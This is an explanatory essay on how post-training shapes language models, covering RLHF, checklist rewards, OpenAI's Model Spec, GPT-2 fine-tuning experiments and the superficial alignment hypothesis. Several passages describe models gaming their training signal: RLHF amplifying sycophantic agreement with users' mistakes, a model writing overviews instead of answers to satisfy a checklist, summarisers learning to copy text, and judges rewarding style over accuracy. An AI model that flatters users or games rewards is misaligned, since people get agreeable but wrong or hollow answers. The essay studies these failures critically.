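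RLHF can turn a slight bias in judges' choices into something the model does almost every time. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with a user's mistake, and judges choose that one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.41/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 1 the factor is 1.5, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 60% of the time, matching the judges' rate. With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model agrees 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if judges slightly favour the longer of two replies. Actual training moves towards the ideal solution but stops short of it.

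*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* found a related conflict when it used Skywork, a highly rated reward model, to choose preference pairs for the post-trained Qwen model. After DPO on those pairs, the model did better on general conversation tests, but its strict IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 68.0%, while its loose score rose slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%. Loose scoring ignores opening and closing lines and some formatting, so the training probably encouraged the model to add them. A judge may like these additions even when the user has ruled them out.

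### Rewards closer to the user's goal

One remedy is to reward replies that lead to a good result later in the conversation. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, does this by simulating the later turns with a model in the role of the user. Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct guess about an ambiguous request is worth 10 to the user, a wrong guess 2, and a clarifying question followed by the right answer 9, because the extra turn is a small inconvenience. If the model guesses correctly 60% of the time, guessing is worth 6.8 on average, so it should ask. If it guesses correctly 95% of the time, guessing is worth 9.6, so it should answer without asking. A reward of this kind can therefore teach a model when to ask, which the instruction to ChatGPT failed to do, but this depends on the simulated user behaving like a real one.

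Another remedy replaces the single score with a checklist for each request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes how this works for 130,000 requests from real chats:

1. Several models write responses of varying quality, and a larger model lists the ways in which a response could fail the request. Each item becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight for its importance.
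2. The model in training writes two responses to each request.
3. An AI judge scores each response on every item from 0 to 100. Where a program can check an item exactly, the program's result counts as well.
4. The weighted average decides which response is better, and the pairs that differ most on some item go into DPO.

In early trials, the model learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added one item to every list, requiring the reply to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary information and suit the context. This item also discourages padding. A penalty on length would too, but it would also penalize long replies to requests that need them.

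Checklist training raised the Qwen model's loose IFEval score from 75.0% to 77.3% and its InFoBench score from 78.1% to 84.1%. It was the only method tested that improved all five benchmarks. The gains are modest, though. An ordinary reward model reached 83.5% on InFoBench, and Skywork did much better than checklist training on AlpacaEval. The main advantage of checklists is that they improved general replies without making the model worse at following exact constraints. The results don't cover long conversations, because the researchers left out chats of more than two turns.

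A checklist drawn from a request can miss sycophancy, because it may not cover whether the user's own claim is true. Judges can penalise false agreement only if they know the facts or if someone has written a question for that specific case, as Sirdeshmukh and colleagues did.

### What a developer means by intent

Designers of any of these rewards must decide whether the model should serve the literal instruction, what pleases the user now, or what the user would want after thinking about it. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, while staying under human oversight.

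*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new passages from the spec that warn against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails in cases its users didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. It should ask for clarification when necessary.

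Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes a new subsection in the revision on using earlier conversations and stored memories to interpret what a person wants. Under the revision's guidance on sycophancy, users can ask for a reply from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because they would probably like it.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Testing is also limited, because a reply can comply with the Spec and still miss what a particular user had in mind. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes grading a model's replies with GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Spec. The researchers checked their scoring rules against human labels, but those labels recorded whether a reply complied. OpenAI also acknowledges that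 its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

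## What happens when GPT-2 itself is trained this way?

OpenAI first trained GPT-2 with human feedback in 2019, more than two years before it published InstructGPT. The training made GPT-2 much better at writing text that its human judges liked on a few narrow tasks. Other researchers later instruction-tuned GPT-2, which taught it to reply to requests, but many of its replies were wrong.

### Human feedback in 2019

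In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for each of four tasks: continuing a book passage in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. Their main models had no instruction tuning, so reinforcement learning started from a model that had only learned to predict text.

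For each passage, GPT-2 wrote four outputs and a labeler picked the best. The reward model gave each output a score r, and its predicted chance that the labeler would pick output i was

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

With only two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With four, if one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the first has a 48% chance of being picked, compared with 25% if the pick were random. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on these scores with PPO and a KL penalty.

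In the two style tasks, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For the happy tone, they adjusted the penalty's strength to hold the KL divergence at about 10. A typical continuation of 24 tokens was then about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the original, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

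The style tasks needed just 5,000 comparisons each, and using 20,000 made almost no difference. Labelers preferred the trained model to base GPT-2 88% of the time for happy text and 86% of the time for descriptive text. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. Base GPT-2 continued with ordinary introductions, while in one of the trained model's continuations the constable stood up and smiled, pleased to see them.

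The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 on scores from a network that recognises positive product reviews. Labelers preferred the version trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. A cheerful scene in a novel has little in common with a five-star review, so people's judgments were more useful than the ready-made measure.

For the summarization task, labelers made 60,000 comparisons throughout training so that the reward model could keep up with GPT-2's changing outputs. The table compares four versions of GPT-2. "Demonstrations" are the human-written summaries that came with the data sets. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

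| Version of GPT-2 | Labelers preferred the feedback-only version (news) | ROUGE (news) | Accurate news summaries | Accurate Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 91% | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Demonstrations only | 80% | 31.1 | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | – | 28.7 | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Demonstrations, then human feedback | 74% | 31.6 | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The feedback-only model had mostly learned to copy, although people appeared to prefer it by a clear margin. It took whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit posts. Copied sentences are usually true, which explains its accuracy. The versions trained on demonstrations wrote more of their own sentences and often swapped names or combined facts wrongly.

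Accuracy alone doesn't explain the labelers' choices. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries. But the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at giving the overall message.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly. The researchers asked them to penalise inaccuracy but did not ask them to penalise copying, and choosing whichever summary copies is much faster than checking every claim. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes to keep training going, so the researchers often noticed a fall in label quality only after a run had finished. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers' choice among four options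 46% of the time, and with each other about 60% of the time.

Another run failed more dramatically because a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the outputs that people would have rated worst. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the language stayed natural. The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had ended.

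GPT-2 was therefore capable enough for RLHF to work in 2019. In both failures, it learned to produce what was rewarded, and the errors were in the labels or the code. But none of these copies of GPT-2 could follow instructions. Each performed one task on whatever text it received, and the summarising models still needed the "TL;DR:" cue.

### Instruction tuning three sizes of GPT-2

In *LaMini-LM*, Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on 2.58 million requests of many kinds, each paired with a response. Some requests came from existing sets such as Alpaca, FLAN and the T0 data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest, as well as all the responses. They tuned versions of GPT-2 with 124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters for five passes over this data, with no preference training afterwards.

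The table gives accuracy before and after tuning, without worked examples in the prompt. The average covers 15 tests.

| Test | 124 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST) | 52.8 → 84.5 | 49.4 → 91.5 | 49.1 → 93.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MultiNLI) | 35.6 → 38.9 | 35.9 → 62.5 | 36.5 → 67.5 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 23.3 → 26.4 | 25.1 → 30.6 | 28.5 → 35.8 |
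| Which ending is most plausible? (HellaSwag) | 30.8 → 30.7 | 45.3 → 43.5 | 50.9 → 48.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 47.4 → 50.6 | 51.4 → 60.8 | 53.0 → 63.0 |

The ten-point rise for the largest GPT-2 is substantial but very uneven. More than 70% of it comes from three of the 15 tests: the film reviews and two versions of MultiNLI. The model improved by about seven points on the science questions and got slightly worse on HellaSwag, where the task is already to continue a text.

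The film-review result probably exaggerates what GPT-2 learned about language. Before tuning, GPT-2 did no better than chance, but neither did GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion, got only 53.0%. Models this strong can surely tell praise from complaint in many reviews, so the untuned models most likely scored low because they handle this test's prompt badly. The tuning data also included requests from collections that cover sentiment and sentence comparison, so GPT-2 had been trained on these kinds of task.

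Very small models gained little. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 improved by 3.2 points on average. Cerebras-GPT, an open family of models with a similar design, improved by 0.7 points at 111 million parameters and 5.7 at 1.3 billion. The smallest GPT-Neo, another open model, dropped by a point, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version gained 4.4.

The choice of data mattered too. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-2 on 52,000 examples from one source at a time. The original Alpaca data raised its benchmark average only from 53.0 to 53.3, while the FLAN data raised it to 57.4. But when eight people graded replies to 114 everyday requests, data in the style of Self-Instruct (the method behind Alpaca) helped more, so benchmarks alone would have been a poor basis for choosing an assistant's training data.

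The wording of the responses can matter as much as the requests. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new responses to Alpaca's requests, the benchmark average rose to 57.6, the highest for any source. The researchers had told it to be as concise as possible, and short answers may suit these tests better.

### Why tuning seemed to hurt small models

FLAN's results seem to rule out much benefit from instruction tuning for a model of GPT-2's size. Wei and colleagues tuned their base model at five sizes and tested each on kinds of task left out of the tuning. Tuning clearly helped the versions with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered the scores of those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million.

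"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that a small model uses its whole capacity to learn the roughly 40 training tasks, while a large one has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

But labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Dolly, a 2023 model from the software company Databricks, also seemed to show that a small model can follow instructions. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Hello Dolly*, made it by tuning GPT-J, then two years old, on the Alpaca data for 30 minutes on one machine. When asked for five science fiction books to read next, the original GPT-J wrote what looked like a blog post about procrastination, while Dolly gave a numbered list of five that included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced a transcript of people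 discussing Poe, and Dolly wrote a letter.

These are a few examples that the developers picked, with no ratings, but the difference is hard to miss. It hardly shows up in benchmark scores. Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card* reports these results for the version trained in 30 minutes:

| Test | GPT-J | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| ARC, harder questions | 36.3% | 37.7% |
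| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| HellaSwag | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 65.1% | 63.4% |

Databricks concluded that such benchmarks are a poor measure of the quality of a model's writing. The tests check whether the model can identify a correct answer, but GPT-J failed with the book list because it never began to answer.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each study tested. FLAN's size experiment measured correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of task. InstructGPT's labelers judged whole replies to the kinds of request the model had trained on, and Dolly's developers also looked at whole replies. Tuning could easily improve a small model's replies and still lower its score on unfamiliar kinds of task. The tuned GPT-2 models also did best on kinds of task covered by their training data.

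In their main tests, Wei and colleagues gave the tuned model plain instructions but gave the untuned base model prompts in GPT-3's format, because the base model wasn't suited to plain instructions. If they did the same in the size experiment, a small tuned model's lower score means that it did worse at following instructions than the base model did at completing a text. It doesn't mean that tuning made the model worse at following instructions, since the base model never had to follow any.

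Some of the tests would also have favoured the base model at any size. One of the three groups of held-out tasks, which included HellaSwag, tested commonsense reasoning, and even the largest FLAN model didn't improve on most commonsense tasks.

The capacity explanation is plausible, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it, and the LaMini results are some evidence against it. If small models lose old abilities because they lack capacity, larger models should lose less on the same data. After LaMini's tuning, GPT-J and LLaMA each lost 9.1 points on HellaSwag, compared with 2.6 for the largest GPT-2, even though they trained for half as long. On a test of filling a gap in a news story, GPT-2 lost 5.9 points, LLaMA 10.6 and GPT-J 19.4. The larger models started with higher scores, so they could lose more, and these tests don't measure transfer to new kinds of task as FLAN's did. Still, some of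 the loss that seems due to limited capacity may come from a change in how the model responds to unfinished text.

FLAN's finding is still a good reason to doubt that a tuned GPT-2 would handle requests unlike its training data, but it is much weaker evidence that tuning a small model is pointless.

### Rebuilding GPT-2 and teaching it to chat

Training a model as capable as GPT-2 from scratch and then adding chat training is now cheap. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a short program that does both, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). He measures the base model with CORE, a combined score on 22 benchmarks, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. According to *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026), a model trained with nanochat passed that score after about three hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, at a cost of $73. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost $43,000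 in 2019. Better chips, software, training algorithms and data all contributed to the saving.

The chat training has up to three stages, none of which uses human preferences. Mid-training introduces conversations and multiple-choice questions, SFT continues with selected conversations, and an optional last stage uses RLVR on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The table shows scores by stage for two models. The smaller one, Karpathy's original 100-dollar version, has 561 million parameters and a CORE score of 0.2219, so it is somewhat weaker than GPT-2. The larger one, *nanochat-d24* (2026), is someone else's adaptation of the program, with 1.38 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Random guessing gives about 25% on the two ARC tests and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

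| Test | 561 million: mid-training | SFT | RLVR | 1.38 billion: base | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | 35.6% | 38.8% | – | 23.9% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| ARC, harder questions | 28.8% | 28.1% | – | 25.0% | 42.5% | 41.9% |
| MMLU | 31.1% | 31.5% | – | 23.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| GSM8K | 2.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 16.5% |

For the smaller model, SFT added very little to what mid-training had already done. The larger model's accuracy on the easier science questions rose from chance level to more than half. This gain doesn't show that the model learned science during SFT, since a base model may fail simply because it has never seen a chat template. The training also included practice on similar questions. Willison, in a post also titled *nanochat*, notes that the project's chat data contain questions from GSM8K and ARC, and others in the style of MMLU.

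In the larger model, reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 6.3 points and barely changed the science and exam scores. The model still got five out of six mathematics problems wrong.

Karpathy reports that a version with 1.9 billion parameters beats GPT-2 on benchmarks, but he describes models of this kind as naive, a bit silly and prone to making things up. He says talking to the 100-dollar model is "a bit like talking to a kindergartener".

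These models show that a model about as capable as GPT-2 can hold a simple conversation after chat training without RLHF. But they have a newer design than GPT-2, and their developers pretrained them on web pages selected for educational value, so an equal benchmark score doesn't mean equal knowledge.

### What the training leaves missing

LaMini-LM helps show what GPT-2 still lacks after instruction tuning, because Wu and colleagues also tuned larger models on the same data. They asked each model 40 questions that a good assistant should reject or decline to answer. Some had false premises, such as who walked on the Moon in 1955, and others asked about the distant future or obscure details. The last column counts the questions for which each model made something up.

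| Model | Tuning data | Average of 15 tests | HellaSwag | Made-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | LaMini | 50.6 | 30.7 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | LaMini | 60.8 | 43.5 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | LaMini | 63.0 | 48.3 | 35 of 40 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | LaMini | 64.7 | 57.2 | 26 of 40 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | LaMini | 65.7 | 63.9 | 12 of 40 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion (Alpaca) | Alpaca | 62.3 | 68.7 | 40 of 40 |

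The largest GPT-2 scored within three points of LLaMA on the benchmark average, but it made up nearly three times as many answers to the trick questions. It also accepted the false premise in all ten questions about events that never happened. A model can learn how to phrase a polite correction from its training data, but it can only use one in the right place if it has also learned the relevant facts, such as that nobody walked on the Moon in 1955.

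The instruction data matters here as well as the pretraining. Alpaca failed all 40 questions, although it has the same base model as the LaMini version of LLaMA. The better data made a large difference to LLaMA and only a small one to GPT-2, which suggests that GPT-2 lacked some of the knowledge needed to benefit from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had written the responses for the training data, made up only one answer. With 40 questions, small differences between models could be due to chance, but the gap of 23 between GPT-2 and LLaMA is too large for that.

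People who graded the models' responses to everyday requests saw the same limits. They generally graded larger models higher, but all the LaMini models stayed far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and did poorly at code, mathematics and logical reasoning. The training did make GPT-2 less offensive. Given 1,000 prompts chosen for their toxic content, the largest version wrote toxic continuations for 129 before tuning and 87 after.

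None of these experiments trained GPT-2 the way InstructGPT was trained, with instruction tuning followed by human feedback on a wide range of requests. The closest was the 2019 summarising model trained on both demonstrations and feedback, and a third of its news summaries still contained errors. Preference training might make a tuned GPT-2's replies clearer or better suited to the request. Making them accurate would be harder, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already gives some of the time.

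A tuned GPT-2 can therefore learn to answer a question and stop, and become quite good at simple tasks it has practised. Asked for the capital of France, it should name a city instead of continuing with a question about Germany. For a less familiar country, it is likely to name a city just as readily, whether or not it learned the right one in pretraining.

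## Was the ability to follow instructions already in the pretrained model?

In the larger base models of 2023 and later, the ability to follow instructions was mostly present after pretraining. A thousand training examples, or even a well-chosen prompt, can get such a model to answer requests, so it probably learned which answers go with which requests during pretraining. The stronger claim that post-training adds only a writing style has much less support.

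### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a base model can already write quiz pages, forum arguments and helpful answers, and post-training gets it to pick the helpful answers. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

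To test this, they built LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Of these examples, 750 came from websites, including highly rated answers on Stack Exchange and how-to articles from wikiHow. They wrote another 200 in the even, helpful tone of an assistant and took the last 50 from Natural Instructions.

People then compared LIMA's replies to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. The last figure attracted attention because OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-003. But all four assistants had different base models from LIMA, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. The comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem because Zhou and colleagues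 tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that careful selection can make up for having far fewer examples.

A smaller version of LLaMA gave similar results. Training it on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise ChatGPT's ratings of its replies, but training it on more varied requests and better answers did.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, and the model failed 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. With 30 conversations added to the training data, it failed one of 46 turns. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA must have learned most of that in pretraining.

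Training on only a thousand examples also left LIMA with gaps in safety. Just 13 of the examples showed the model refusing a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the harmful intent was implicit, as when it gave advice on drugging a neighbour's barking dog.

### Prompting instead of training

If post-training mostly selects a format, a base model and its tuned version should usually agree on the next token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model reply to a request. For each token in the reply, they gave the base model the same request and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

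The tuned Llama 2 model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that tuning moved up most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and the opening words of refusals. In one reply, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed were the base model's first choices. The two models differed less as a reply went on.

These percentages understate the difference. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's earlier words, and after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. Even so, the base model would have chosen a different token about 45 times in a 200-token reply. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change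 could be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long. It describes a helpful assistant and gives three example requests with answers in the style of ChatGPT. AI judges scored replies to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

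| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For two of the three models, the prompt did better than the developer's own post-training. The style of the examples mattered a lot. When the prompt gave plain, correct answers instead, the smaller Llama scored only 3.18. That fits the hypothesis, but it could also mean that the judges were mainly rewarding style. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still require training.

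Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found a larger gap on a test that includes follow-up requests. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4. With the URIAL prompt, it scored 7.96 out of 10 on first requests and 5.04 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the released GPT-4. The follow-up score was low partly because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding a second turn to them raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

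The released models had also been trained on far more than three examples. For a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With good examples, the two methods did almost equally well on first requests, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Fine-tuning apparently carried over better to situations the examples didn't cover.

They also found that the decoding rule explained much of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues had always picked the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on first requests with no examples and 6.99 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned version did well at almost any setting. So an answer was often already Mistral's most likely continuation, and tuning made good answers reliable even when the program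 sampled tokens at random.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the questions from the URIAL prompt and left only the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83, almost the same as with both questions and answers (6.95) and well above its score with no examples (6.25). Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.69. The examples seem to have helped more by showing the model what good answers look like than by showing how answers relate to questions.

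### Training on answers without requests

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports a similar result for training. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with every request replaced by an empty string, a method they call response tuning. The loss for a response y is then −log p(y) instead of −log p(y | x), so the training data never links a response to a request x.

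They compared the model with the same base model tuned on the complete LIMA examples. An AI judge picked the better reply, with an adjustment for length, and a win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The table also includes base models they trained on a single kind of text, and one they didn't train further but combined with three hand-written rules.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against full instruction tuning |
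|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| LIMA's responses without the requests | 43.3% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% |

Response tuning closed most of the gap. This doesn't seem to depend on responses that begin by repeating the request, which could let the model work out how requests and responses are connected. The researchers estimated that slightly under 10% of responses begin this way. When they removed these openings from the data for another base model, OLMo, its win rate stayed about the same.

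Their own explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable answers but gives all such answers too little probability to write them. They checked this with a ranking test. For two randomly chosen requests and their responses, they tested whether

p(response | request) > p(other response | request)

where the "other response" is a good answer to the other request. The base model passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%, where chance would be about 50%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore did nothing to improve this kind of matching.

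An invented example shows how a model could pass the test and still fail to answer. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model's odds are 9,000 for writing another request, 90 for a tiramisu recipe and 1 for a biography of Napoleon. The model ranks the recipe far above the biography but writes it only about 1% of the time. If response tuning makes every kind of answer 1,000 times as likely relative to other text, the odds become 9,000 to 90,000 to 1,000. The model then writes the recipe 90% of the time, even though training increased the odds of the biography by the same factor.

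The ranking test is fairly easy, though, because a model can pass by giving more probability to a response on the same subject as the request. The result doesn't show that a base model gives more probability to a correct answer than to a plausible wrong one.

Training a model on only one kind of text, such as poems, is a harder test, because poems are bad answers to most requests. Yet the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also answered most requests normally, but tended to end its answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training solutions did. It followed the full mathematical style only when a request closely resembled its training problems.

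The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game and did no better than the base model. The researchers suspect this is partly because nearly all games start with one of a few moves, so the model learned to produce those openings whatever the prompt. The chess data also contained nothing like a request, only the two players' ratings followed by a list of moves. Narrow training can bring out general instruction following, but not with every kind of text.

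The three rules show how simple a useful change can be. At each step, the program multiplied the base model's probability for each token w by a second probability that depended only on the rules:

p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) × p_rules(w | text so far) / Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules were:

1. Make the end marker steadily more likely as the reply gets longer.
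2. Raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, make the model less likely to write "I" or "We", with which the base model often began a needless refusal.
3. Make tokens less likely if they have already appeared in the reply.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the connection between the request and the answer must come from the base model. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%. But the researchers chose the rules by studying how the base model went wrong on practice requests, and a win rate of 24.4% is still poor. Of the three sample answers they print, they consider only one really good.

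Llama 2's developers may have put instruction data into its pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. But OLMo's developers hadn't intentionally included any, and response tuning still gave it almost the same win rate, 43.7%.

### What a thousand examples leave out

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges comparing chat replies. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correct answers instead. They tuned base models on up to about 10,000 examples for a task and found that scores kept rising, roughly following

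P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and task. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. A larger b means that extra examples help less. The table applies the formula to all the tasks for this model.

| Task | b | Relative gain from ten times as many examples |
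|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that need two facts | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following constraints (demanding training data) | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following constraints (simpler training data) | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% |

These figures partly support both sides. Training on more than a thousand examples clearly improves mathematics further, but the gains shrink quickly, and doubling the mathematics score would take about 200 times as many examples. The gains are also smaller for following constraints, which is closer to what LIMA studied.

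Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that comparing models' replies can be badly misleading. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% of test problems right and the maths-tuned model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from LIMA, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's replies 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. The judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that need two facts, but a high win rate for a lightly tuned model is still weak evidence that it can do the task.

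To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This doesn't establish their conclusion that models learn some of their abilities after pretraining. The models had to solve each problem without worked examples in the prompt, and the training solutions demonstrated a step-by-step method, so a base model might already have the skills but need many demonstrations before it applies them consistently. The researchers allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

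Their experiment with new facts has the same difficulty. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining and wrote two questions about each. One asked directly about the event, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that singer's father. After training on the events, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. A version given reasoning training before it was trained on the events scored 81% and 55%.

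Post-training can therefore add facts, so a strict reading of the hypothesis is wrong. But even with the event in the prompt, the base model got only 49% of the direct questions right, compared with 86% for the trained version. The base model wasn't missing the fact, so much of the benefit must come from getting the model to use information already in its prompt.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy a stronger model's abilities. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models started following instructions, and raters judged about 70% of the replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The table gives LLaMA's scores on Natural Questions, the factual test on which GPT-2 had scored 4.1%.

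| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT made it less accurate on this test, although some of the drop may come from scoring that expects a short answer, as with InstructGPT. But LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained version 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT gives a list again when asked the same question a second time. Training on more conversations hardly improved the ratings, while using a larger base model did.

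Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, although people often cite this paper against it. Their results count against the idea that a small model can acquire a large model's knowledge by imitating its replies. They also add to the evidence that raters who lack time or expertise can mistake a confident style for a correct answer.

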